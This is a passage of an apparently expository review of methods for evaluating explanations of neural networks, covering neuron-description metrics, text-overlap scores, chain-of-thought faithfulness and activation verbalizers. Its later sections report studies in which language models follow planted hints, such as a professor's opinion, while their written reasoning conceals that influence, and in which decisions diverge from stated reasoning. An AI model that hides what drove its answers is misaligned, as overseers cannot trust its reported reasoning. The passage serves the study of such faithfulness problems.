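|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Each of the top 100 photographs has about seven or eight times the average effect. But together they make up only 0.2% of the collection, which is too few to represent the neuron.

One neuron in the study responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. The description "snow" would get an excellent score on the neuron's top images, but it leaves out the dog-like animals, so it wouldn't help a developer find out whether the network connects dogs with snow.

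Describe-and-Dissect uses a variant of this comparison to choose among candidate descriptions. It measures CLIP similarity between images generated from each candidate and the images that most activate the neuron. Bai and colleagues point out that this similarity doesn't account for how strongly the generated images activate the neuron, so they combine it with a ranking by activation.

### Predicting activations on every image

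CLIP is most useful as a simulator, a model that predicts from a neuron's description how active the neuron will be on each image. Oikarinen and Weng used SigLIP for this, a relative of CLIP whose training suits it better to images that contain several concepts. They calibrated it on labeled images so that its outputs approximate the probability that a person would say a concept is present.

Their own descriptions are weighted lists of concepts, and an ordinary one-phrase description is a list with one entry. One list for the neuron that responds to snow and dogs begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. If SigLIP assigns these concepts probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 for a photograph, they add 2.50 + 0.26 + 0.39 = 3.15 to the predicted activation.

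The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations on photographs that played no part in writing the description, 10,000 of them for ImageNet. Most will have nothing to do with the description, which is useful, because a correct description should also predict when the neuron stays quiet. For neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average correlations were:

| Method | Average correlation |
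|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 |
| Linear Explanations, concepts from dataset labels | 0.29 |
| Linear Explanations, concepts from SigLIP | 0.38 |

Even a correlation of 0.38 is low, because it means the predictions account for roughly 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in a typical neuron's activation. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss. On a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1 and a constant average scores 0, their best method scored 0.07 and the three older methods scored about 0.02 or less.

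So descriptions that looked quite good compared with class names predict rather little. Some of the shortfall may come from SigLIP's mistakes in recognizing concepts. But of the three approaches, only this one tests a description against the unit's full range of activations, at least on images like those in the test set.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Correlation is only one way to compare predictions with activations. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that 19 published evaluations fit a common framework, which they call NeuronEval. It has three main ingredients:

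- The activation vector lists how active the unit is on each input.
- The concept vector lists whether, or how probably, the described concept is present in each input. It can come from human labels or from a model such as CLIP.
- The metric turns the two vectors into a single score.

The paper's example is a neuron that responds only to pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector for the description "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0).

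Recall is the share of activating images that contain the concept, here 2 of 3. Precision is the share of images containing the concept that activate the neuron, here 2 of 2. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of images that both contain the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one, here 2 of 3.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
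| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", and precision is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Only IoU gives the right description, "pet", the highest score. In a very common evaluation, people look at a neuron's top images and say whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this evaluation is equivalent to measuring recall, so it can't penalize a description for being too broad. An average CLIPScore over the top images presumably has much the same weakness.

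Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests for metrics. Both start with a concept that correctly describes the neuron. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of the concept's labels, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, as if the description were too broad. Either change makes the description worse, so a sound metric should give it a lower score. They ran the tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a metric's score had to fall noticeably in more than 90% of cases every time they ran the test.

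Of 18 metrics, five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the curve of precision against recall). These are some of the results on real units:

| Metric | Units where it fell, missing labels | Units where it fell, extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
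| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |

Most failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit is active on exactly 10 of 10,000 images. If a description wrongly covers 10 more, accuracy drops from 1 to 0.999, because the other 9,980 images still count as correct. IoU drops from 1 to 0.5.

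The last row of the table shows that the choice of images can make a good metric fail. Some researchers save money by computing correlation on a sample that is half top-activating inputs and half random ones. With so many top-activating inputs, correlation behaves more like recall and fails the extra-labels test. Researchers who report a correlation therefore also need to say how they chose the inputs.

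Oikarinen and colleagues treat their tests as necessary but not sufficient. They also checked, on units with known concepts, whether each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, while recall got 0.67. They have reservations about cosine similarity because it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. They ran the missing-labels and extra-labels tests only with true labels, so a metric that passes them does not guard against errors that CLIP makes when it fills in the concept vector.

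### Drawing the description

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) gives the description to an image generator, runs the resulting images through the target model, and compares the unit's activations with those on a control set of natural photographs. This avoids having to find the concept in existing images. The comparison uses two scores. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control image, so 0.5 is chance level. MAD is the difference between the average activations on the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

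CoSy does test the target model, because the model's activations determine both scores. It also passed a reasonable check on the output units of four networks, where true class names got an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 and random ones got 0.44 to 0.49. On hidden units of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95 and MILAN 0.44. A third method, INVERT, scored 0.96, but it had an advantage because it chooses descriptions by maximizing AUC.

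These scores depend on the generator being able to draw the description. MILAN often produces phrases such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which generators draw badly. Kopf and colleagues reply that a description should be understandable anyway, but "white areas" is understandable, and for some units it may be correct.

The target model also has to respond to generated images much as it does to photographs. Kopf and colleagues found that output units responded slightly more strongly to generated images, though the responses to the two kinds of image overlapped considerably. They didn't check this for hidden units, the units that need descriptions.

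The generated images must also not contain relevant features that the description omits. If the generator usually puts huskies on snow, the description "husky" will get a high score for a unit that responds only to snow. CoSy would then support the kind of wrong description that a developer is trying to catch. Generating images of huskies on grass, and of snow without dogs, would help to distinguish a husky unit from a snow unit.

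Even with a perfect image generator, CoSy's scores can miss that a description is too narrow. In NeuronEval's missing-labels test, MAD fell for only 59.8% of real units and CoSy's version of AUC for 52.8%. For the neuron that responds to pets, generated dogs would activate it about as much as a mixture of dogs and cats, so "dog" would score about as well as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to the use of generated images, which show only some of the inputs that contain a concept. A high CoSy score is therefore decent evidence that the described concept activates the unit, but not that the unit responds only to that concept.

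### What CLIP gets wrong

When CLIP or a similar model supplies the concept vector, its errors become errors in the score. CLIP is fairly good at recognizing objects. Hessel and colleagues paired correct captions with copies that had one wrong noun phrase, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore was higher for the correct caption 87.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That test doesn't cover word order or relations between objects. "A dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" contain the same words, and researchers have often found CLIP weak at telling such pairs apart. If a unit responds only when a dog chases a cat, CLIP may score the right description and its reverse almost equally.

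Layout is another weak point. Haque, Murshed and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Image Similarity Metric for Scene Composition Structure*, took a photograph with horizontal bands of water, trees and sky and rotated it by 90 degrees. CLIP's similarity between the original and the rotated copy was 0.93. A copy with added noise, which left the layout unchanged, scored lower, at 0.81. This insensitivity is often desirable, since a sideways beach is still a beach. But many units respond to orientation or position, and CLIP would be a poor judge of whether such a unit prefers horizontal or vertical bands. (Haque and colleagues compared images with images, so the result is only indirect evidence about matching images with text.)

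Using the same model to write descriptions and grade them can also hide that model's errors. Suppose CLIP confuses wolves with huskies. CLIP-Dissect might then label a wolf neuron "husky", and a CLIP simulator would predict high activation on the wolf photographs, so the wrong label would score well. Oikarinen and Weng warn that an explainer could even get a high score with a meaningless code if the simulator shared it, so they require the explainer and simulator to be different models.

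Their experiment meets this requirement only partly, because they used two versions of SigLIP. They acknowledge that this may have favored the descriptions whose concepts came from SigLIP. The right check is to run the simulation with a model from another family, and those descriptions kept their lead when they did so. The mpnet column in the comparison with class names is a similar check, and CLIP-Dissect came first there too.

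### Whether a unit has one meaning

Some recent scores measure whether a unit is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to a single concept. Researchers are especially interested in sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's activations using many new units, only a few of which are active at a time. They hope each new unit will stand for one concept.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) introduced the MonoSemanticity score. A unit's score is the average similarity between pairs of images, measured by a separate image encoder, with more weight given to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. Units that responded to close-up koalas or to hockey scored about 0.9. When 71 people chose the more consistent of two sets of images, their majority choices agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was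 93.5% for pairs with very different scores but only 55.7% for pairs within 0.1 of each other, so a small difference in score barely predicts which set people will find more consistent.

The score depends heavily on the encoder. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that the average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 with CLIP but 0.07 with another encoder, DINOv3, so a unit that responded to images at random would get about those scores. In their experiments, CLIP gave the highest scores whichever model the autoencoder came from. They propose a score that needs no outside encoder and measures how much the images that activate a unit also activate the same other units.

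The same issue complicates comparisons between kinds of data. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports scores of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for language at one layer of a vision-language model, and suggests that single-concept units are harder to learn for images. That may be true, but a reader would want to know what a random unit scores on images and on language.

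Even an accurate measure of coherence evaluates the unit, not its description. The MonoSemanticity score doesn't take a description as input, so the koala unit would still score 0.9 if someone relabeled it "hockey". The neuron that responds to snow and to dogs would probably get a low score, even though "snow, and more weakly dogs" describes it well.

Even when a unit's top images are coherent, more than one description may fit them. If they all show huskies on snow, the score will be high because the images are similar, whether the unit responds to the dog, the snow or only the two together. The score can help a researcher find units that a short phrase might describe, but she still has to test the phrase, preferably on images that show the dog or the snow but not both.

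## Using caption-overlap scores for written reasons

A CLIP score compares a text with images. If people have written explanations for the same cases, researchers can instead compare the method's text with theirs, usually using scores developed for translation, summarization and captioning. The result can be anything from irrelevant to fairly good evidence of faithfulness, depending on what those people knew about the target model.

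### How the scores work

Most of these scores count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The explanation under test is the candidate, and the human-written text is the reference. BLEU starts from precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

$$p_n=\frac{\text{number of the candidate's } n\text{-grams that match the reference}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in the candidate}}$$

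Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, limit how often a word can count as a match. Without the limit, a candidate that repeats "the" seven times would have perfect precision against "the cat is on the mat". The reference contains "the" only twice, so the candidate gets 2/7. BLEU then combines the precisions for runs of one to four words:

$$\text{BLEU}=\min\left(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\right)\times(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

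Here $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the candidate and the reference, and the first factor lowers the score of candidates that are too short.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, summarize the main alternatives:

- ROUGE measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the candidate. A variant called ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between.
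- METEOR combines precision and recall for single words. If it finds no exact match, it accepts word stems, synonyms and paraphrases, so "running" can match "run".
- CIDEr gives each n-gram a weight and computes the cosine similarity between the weighted counts of the two texts.

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed the score in *CIDEr* to capture the consensus among many people describing the same image. A run of words (an n-gram) gets more weight if people use it for few images, so a rare word missing from the references lowers the score more than a common one does. The score averages over the references and, as *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, gives equal weight to runs of one, two, three and four words.

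BERTScore replaces exact matches with similarities. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector that also reflects the words around it. Each token in one text is then matched with the most similar token in the other. If the reference has $m$ tokens, the candidate has $k$ tokens, and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between token $i$ of the reference and token $j$ of the candidate, then

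$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,s_{ij},\qquad P=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{i}\,s_{ij},\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", which has the right meaning but shares only one word with the reference. BERTScore is meant to avoid such mistakes.

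Raw BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaled version, $(F-b)/(1-b)$, where $F$ is the raw score and $b$ is the average score for random sentence pairs. If $b$ were 0.85, a raw score of 0.91 would become 0.40. Researchers therefore need to state which version they report.

### The husky example

Suppose a person looks at a photo of a husky and writes "it has pointed ears and a thick grey coat". Two methods explain why the snow-based classifier answered "husky":

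| Explanation | Correct about the classifier? | Word-overlap F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| it has pointed ears and a grey coat | No | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| there is snow behind it | Yes | 0.14 | 0 |

Word-overlap F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both sentences. The first explanation shares 8 words with the reference, which gives 2 × 8/(8 + 9), or 0.94. The second shares only "it", which gives 2 × 1/(5 + 9), or 0.14. Its BLEU is zero because it shares no pair of consecutive words with the reference. BERTScore would probably rank the two explanations in the same order, since the reference mentions nothing like snow.

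Papineni and colleagues caution that BLEU scores will often differ from people's judgments of individual sentences and only need to match them when averaged over a test set. Averaging evens out differences in style, but it doesn't help if every reference describes the dog. They found that a human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two, so BLEU scores aren't comparable between papers that use different numbers of references.

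### Why people think the label is right

The largest collections of written reasons have the same problem as the husky reference. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) started with 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers saw the sentences and the correct label, and were asked to explain why the label holds. In one pair, one sentence says that an adult is holding a stick and the other says that an adult is walking away empty-handed. The worker explained that someone who holds a stick isn't empty-handed. This is a good reason for the label "contradiction", but the worker had no information about any classifier.

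Classifiers can choose the same labels for different reasons. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that saw only the second sentence of each pair was right 67% of the time, because words like "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. If a classifier relies on "sleeping", a faithful explanation of its decision would look nothing like the workers' reasons.

Camburu and colleagues trained three systems to produce labels and reasons, and graded samples of the reasons by hand:

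| System | BLEU | Correct reasons | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a label, then writes a reason for it | 22.40 | 34.68% | 83.96% |
| Writes a reason, then chooses a label from the reason alone | 24.14 | 49.8% | 81.59% |
| The same, with an attention mechanism | 27.58 | 64.27% | 81.71% |

When Camburu and colleagues compared one worker's reasons with those of two others, BLEU was only 22.51 on a scale from 0 to 100. By this measure, the first system was about as good as a person, although roughly two thirds of its reasons were wrong. The researchers concluded that BLEU is unreliable for this task. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) notes that papers using e-SNLI instead compare 50 to 100 randomly chosen reasons by hand, because people word their reasons so differently.

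BLEU ranked the three systems in the same order as the manual grades, but those grades measure whether a reason justifies the label, which is also a form of plausibility. The design of the second and third systems is a better argument for them. The network that chooses the label sees only the written reason, so the label depends on the text.

Even this doesn't guarantee a faithful reason. A classifier that read only the workers' reasons could recover the label 96.83% of the time, so the wording often reveals the label. The network that writes the reason could pick the label "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping" and then write a sentence in the style that signals that label.

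*e-ViL* (2021) extends this kind of evaluation to questions about images, using three datasets of human-written reasons. In its example, a girl's big smile and her team's goal are both good reasons to think she is happy, but they share almost no wording, so overlap is a poor guide even to plausibility. The benchmark therefore relies on human ratings, which correlate only weakly with the overlap scores. But its developers used a combination of BERTScore, ROUGE-L, CIDEr, METEOR and another captioning score to choose the systems' settings, because human ratings would have cost too much. So overlap with human reasons can influence which explanations a method produces even if the final evaluation doesn't use overlap scores.

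The human ratings don't measure faithfulness either. Raters judged whether a reason justified the answer, and *e-ViL* leaves testing faithfulness to future work. One system, RVT, received little information about the image, but its reasons got higher average ratings than those of two systems that used image features. *e-ViL* attributes this to the language model GPT-2, which learned to write convincing reasons without relying much on the image.

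The benchmark's overall score also gives zero to any reason for a wrong answer, a simplification its developers acknowledge. If the snow-based classifier calls a wolf a husky and the explanation is "because there is snow", the explanation gets no credit, even though it is correct and would help a developer fix the classifier.

### Captions of a neuron's images

Some references depend on the target model without stating what it computes. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) collected MILANNOTATIONS, a set of human captions for 20,000 neurons in seven networks, to train and test MILAN, the neuron-description method in the earlier comparisons of CLIP scores. People described the 15 image regions that activated each neuron most, so a different neuron would have produced different captions. This makes the captions much better references than reasons written without considering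 any model, although they cover only a neuron's strongest responses.

On one network that MILAN hadn't seen in training, its descriptions had an average BERTScore of 0.38 against the human captions, compared with 0.24 for the older method Network Dissection. The paper describes this experiment as mainly a sanity check, not direct evidence that MILAN is useful or reliable. In one of the failures it shows, MILAN described a neuron as responding to "noodle dishes", where a person had listed animals, food, instruments and other objects in yellow and green.

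*DeViL* (2023) draws a stronger conclusion from the same kind of evidence, saying that its quantitative and qualitative results validate the goal of faithfully decoding visual features into language. On these captions, its method had an average BERTScore of 0.382, compared with 0.381 for the captioning model ClipCap and 0.362 for MILAN. These scores show that DeViL's texts resemble human captions, but they're weak evidence of faithfulness, especially since Bai and colleagues found that a constant label outscored three other methods on a sample of the same dataset.

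A better argument for MILAN comes from an experiment that changed the target model. MILAN's developers trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test photographs with randomly chosen class names written on them, compared with 69.9% on photographs without misleading text. The developers then looked for neurons whose descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter", and deleted those that mattered least for accuracy on ordinary photographs. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9 percentage points. The number 13 was chosen partly using misleading photographs; without them, the improvement was 3.1 points. When the developers applied the same procedure to all neurons, ignoring the descriptions, the improvement was less than 1 point. This is evidence that the descriptions identified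 neurons involved in the classifier's reliance on written text.

### When the reference states a known mechanism

Text similarity can be evidence of faithfulness if the reference correctly states how the system works. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions. Some are mathematical formulas or operations on strings of letters. Others are language models instructed to follow a rule, such as returning a country's capital unless the country is in South America. An interpretability method has to describe each function after trying inputs and observing the outputs.

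A description that matches the reference in meaning is now correct about the system, because the reference is. What remains is the problem of measuring whether the meanings match. Suppose the reference is "the classifier relies on the snow":

| Candidate | Correct? | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|
| the classifier never relies on the snow | No | 0.92 |
| the classifier relies on the dog | No | 0.83 |
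| snowy ground determines its answer | Yes | 0 |

BERTScore should help with the paraphrase in the last row, since "snowy" is close to "snow" and "determines" is fairly close to "relies". The negation is harder because the formula averages "never", which reverses the claim, with six good matches. Suppose the six words shared with the reference each have a similarity of 0.95 and "never" has a best match of 0.5. Precision is then 0.89, recall is 0.95 and F is 0.92. These similarities are invented, and adding "never" could also change the vectors of the words around it.

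A missing exception is also easy to overlook. "Maps countries to capitals" has a word-overlap F1 of 0.67 with "maps countries to capitals except in South America", although it omits what a developer looking for faults would most want to know. When Schwettmann and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, it rated those two descriptions as highly similar and treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same function. Newer models would probably do better, which a researcher can check by giving the judge pairs with such errors.

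FIND therefore uses neither BLEU nor BERTScore. For most of its text descriptions, it checks whether a language model can use the description to pick which of three input-output pairs came from the function. Given "maps countries to capitals", for instance, the model should choose Germany and Berlin over ruby and red. If a method writes code, the benchmark runs the code and compares its outputs with the function's.

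These tests differ in strictness. On the string functions, GPT-4's descriptions passed 82% of the time, but its code reproduced the outputs only 23% of the time. GPT-4 may sometimes have written a correct description but bad code, which would explain some of the gap. But Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that the test with three pairs is lenient. When a function has an exception, only two of the test's ten questions involve it, so a description that omits the exception can still score well. GPT-4 almost never found the exceptions, yet it scored slightly higher on functions that had them than on functions that didn't.

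### Checking whether the reason follows the model

Another approach, which requires no human-written reference, is to change part of the image and check whether the written reason still fits the model's behavior. Suppose the model answers "husky" and its written reason mentions only the ears. If replacing the snow with grass changes the answer to "wolf", the reason left out something that mattered. This test is better at catching omissions than at confirming what a reason says, so a researcher would have to change the ears to test the claim about them.

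In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treated a neuron's description as a prediction of when it would be active. They tested GPT-4's descriptions of 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, using only descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 in an earlier automated evaluation. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. On average, the neurons were active for 64% of the inputs that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the inputs that activated them. Huang and colleagues also replaced neurons' activations with ones from other inputs, and found little or no evidence that the neurons affected the model's output in the way the descriptions implied.

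Researchers can edit the reasoning that a language model writes out. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, used tasks where a fixed rule turns an intermediate text into a decision. In one task, a model marks each item on a chemistry rubric as true or false and then adds up the student's grade. They changed some of the items so that the rule implied a new grade, then asked the model for its decision again.

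The study covered 12 models and four benchmarks. On a fact-checking benchmark, the models' decisions agreed with their intermediate answers in about 72% of cases on average, but agreed both before and after the edit in only about 49%. The largest drop, from 74% to 16%, was for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model tracing the steps of short computer programs. A score that only compared the original reasoning with the original answer would not have shown these drops.

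Some models may have read the edited text and then applied the rule incorrectly, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that they ignored the text. When Somov and colleagues let an external tool apply the rule, most of the problem disappeared. The tool makes the system's decision follow from the text by design, but this doesn't show that the model would use the text without the tool.

### Mentioning a hint and admitting its influence

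Even when the experiment changes the input, someone still has to decide whether the written reasoning acknowledges the change. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, studied how much this judgment matters. He used 12 open-weight language models, from 7 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. He kept the 10,276 cases where a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, and classified the reasoning in three ways:

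- Word matching looked for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". It counted 74.4% of cases as faithful.
- A pipeline used the same patterns, then passed the cases without a match to three language models, which decided by majority vote. It counted 82.6% as faithful.
- Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer. It counted 69.7% as faithful.

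The gap varied widely by hint type. For sycophancy hints, such as a professor's opinion, the pipeline counted 97.3% of cases as faithful and Sonnet counted 53.9%. Only the pipeline counted the reasoning as faithful in 883 of these 2,034 cases, and only Sonnet did in 2. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.06. For hints about how a grader would score the answer, the gap was only 2.9 percentage points, and kappa was 0.42. For metadata hints, Sonnet counted more cases as faithful than the pipeline did, partly because it accepted indirect references such as "expected format".

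The choice of classifier also changed which models ranked highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the pipeline (98.9%) but seventh with Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90). With only 12 models, it's unclear how closely the rankings agree in general.

Young argues that the classifiers measure different constructs. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, but that after careful analysis of the chemistry it also arrives at B. Word matching counts this as faithful because the response mentions the hint, while Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because the reasoning claims to be independent of the hint. Young considers both readings defensible.

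Sonnet's classification seems to fit the definition of faithfulness used here better in this example. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so a reader who believes the chemistry settled the question will probably be misled. A mention of the hint may still be enough for someone who only wants a warning that one was present. But Sonnet's classifications aren't ground truth either. Young had no human labels to check any of the three classifiers against, and all three use only the visible text, which may not show how the model reached its answer.

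Rates from different papers are even harder to compare. Young cites an earlier study that reported a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas his pipeline gave 94.8% and Sonnet gave 74.8%. The earlier study also used different prompts and a different version of the model, so the classifier may explain only part of the difference. Young recommends applying at least two classifiers to the same cases, publishing the exact prompts for any language-model judge, and reporting the range of results.

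## Scoring text that describes a language model's activations

Young's classifiers could only examine the reasoning that a model writes down. Activation verbalizers work from the model's activations and are meant to reveal what it leaves out. But nobody can write a reference text for an activation the way a person can caption a photo, so researchers have mostly scored verbalizers by asking them questions whose answers the researchers already know, or by checking whether another model can rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's text.

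### Verbalizers that answer questions

Patchscopes, one of the simplest verbalization methods, requires no training. A researcher runs a sentence through the target model, copies the activation at the last token, and inserts it into a second model that is processing a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The second model, often a copy of the first, then completes the prompt.

Other verbalizers learn from examples. The LatentQA dataset pairs activations with questions that an instruction in the target model's prompt answers. A verbalizer trained on it receives the activations for every token of an input and answers a question about them. Activation oracles (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) also answer questions but train on a wider mix of tasks, such as predicting the words around the one that produced the activation.

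A researcher can grade any of these by matching the output against a reference answer. For example, when the input mentions the United States and the question asks for the country's currency, the verbalizer's output counts as correct if it contains "dollar".

Li and colleagues investigated whether such a score says anything about the target model. They used Llama 3 and Ministral, two models with about 8 billion parameters, and six categories of fact, including the currencies of countries and the sports of athletes. Each model served as both target and verbalizer. As a baseline, they gave the same model the input text and the question but no activations. The average accuracies were:

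| Model | Text only | LatentQA-trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Neither method beat the baseline on average, even though the scoring favored Patchscopes, which produces one output for each layer of the verbalizer and needed only one of them to be correct. Results varied on individual tasks. With Llama 3, the trained verbalizer did better than the baseline at naming athletes' sports (84% against 76%) but worse at naming the country that a dish comes from (45% against 58%).

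A good score on these questions can't show that a verbalizer revealed anything a reader of the input wouldn't already know, though these results don't prove that the verbalizers ignored the activations.

A verbalizer could also answer correctly by recovering the input text from the activations and then using its own knowledge of, say, currencies. To test how well this would work, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to recover a text from its activations, then gave the recovered text to an ordinary copy of Llama 3 and asked the same questions. When the separate model used the activations for every token, accuracy averaged 0.64, the same as for the trained verbalizer. With a single activation, it was about 0.3, somewhat below Patchscopes. So for these questions, the activations may contribute little beyond the input text.

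### When the two models have learned different facts

It is more informative to ask about facts that only the target model has learned. Li and colleagues made up people with six attributes each, such as a country of origin and a favorite food, and trained the target model on their biographies. The verbalizer had never encountered these people. For country of origin, with Llama 3, the results were:

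| Made-up people | Text only | LatentQA-trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the associations of each name | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| The same attributes, shuffled among the people | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Invented names with invented attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The verbalizer's accuracy of 0.72 almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the attributes. Its answers then matched the original attributes better than the ones the target model had actually learned. Apparently the verbalizer was mostly inferring each person's country from the name, so the 0.72 is not good evidence that it reads what the target model has learned.

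The failures may have occurred because the activations given to the verbalizer did not contain the facts, even though the target model had learned them. A model might recall someone's favorite food only when the text calls for it. In a related experiment, a simple classifier trained directly on activations also recovered only 18% to 38% of the attributes.

This excuse doesn't cover the reverse experiment, in which the verbalizer had learned about the invented people and the target model had not. A faithful verbalizer should have had nothing to report. Instead, the LatentQA-trained verbalizer gave the "right" attribute 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes did so 24% to 50% of the time. Lucky guesses may account for some of this, because each attribute had few possible values. But even a lucky guess must have come from the verbalizer's own training, since the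 target model had never seen these values. A verbalizer could therefore attribute to a target model something that only the verbalizer has learned.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) say in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracles are hard to evaluate because they may be able to recover the input text. *Activation Oracles* describes an informal test in which a model wrote fourteen details about the film *Her*, three of them wrong. The oracle flagged three details as doubtful, two of them correctly. Asking the model follow-up questions about its own accuracy worked about as well, so the researchers didn't pursue this use of the oracle.

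A verbalizer does outperform the text on some questions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried for each question, Qwen answered more accurately when it read a verbalizer's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document.

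This improves on a test that the text-only baseline can pass, but the result depends on which model reads the text. Given only the documents, Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was far more accurate than Qwen. The descriptions therefore seem to reveal information that Qwen represents but fails to report, which an auditor might value, but they don't show that the information can't be inferred from the text.

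### Rebuilding the activation

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders don't need questions or reference answers. Anthropic considers an explanation good if another model can accurately reconstruct the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the system as follows:

1. Run a text through the target model and record the activation $h$ at one token, in a middle or late layer.
2. Give $h$ to the verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target model and writes an explanation $z$ in several short paragraphs.
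3. Give $z$, but not $h$, to the reconstructor, which starts as a copy of the target model's lower layers and returns an estimate of the activation, $R(z)$.
4. Adjust the reconstructor so that its estimates get closer to $h$, and reward the verbalizer for explanations that lead to close estimates.
5. Repeat with many other texts.

The training loss is the average squared distance between the activation and the estimate:

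$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the reconstructor reduces it to 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. Perfect reconstruction scores 1. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

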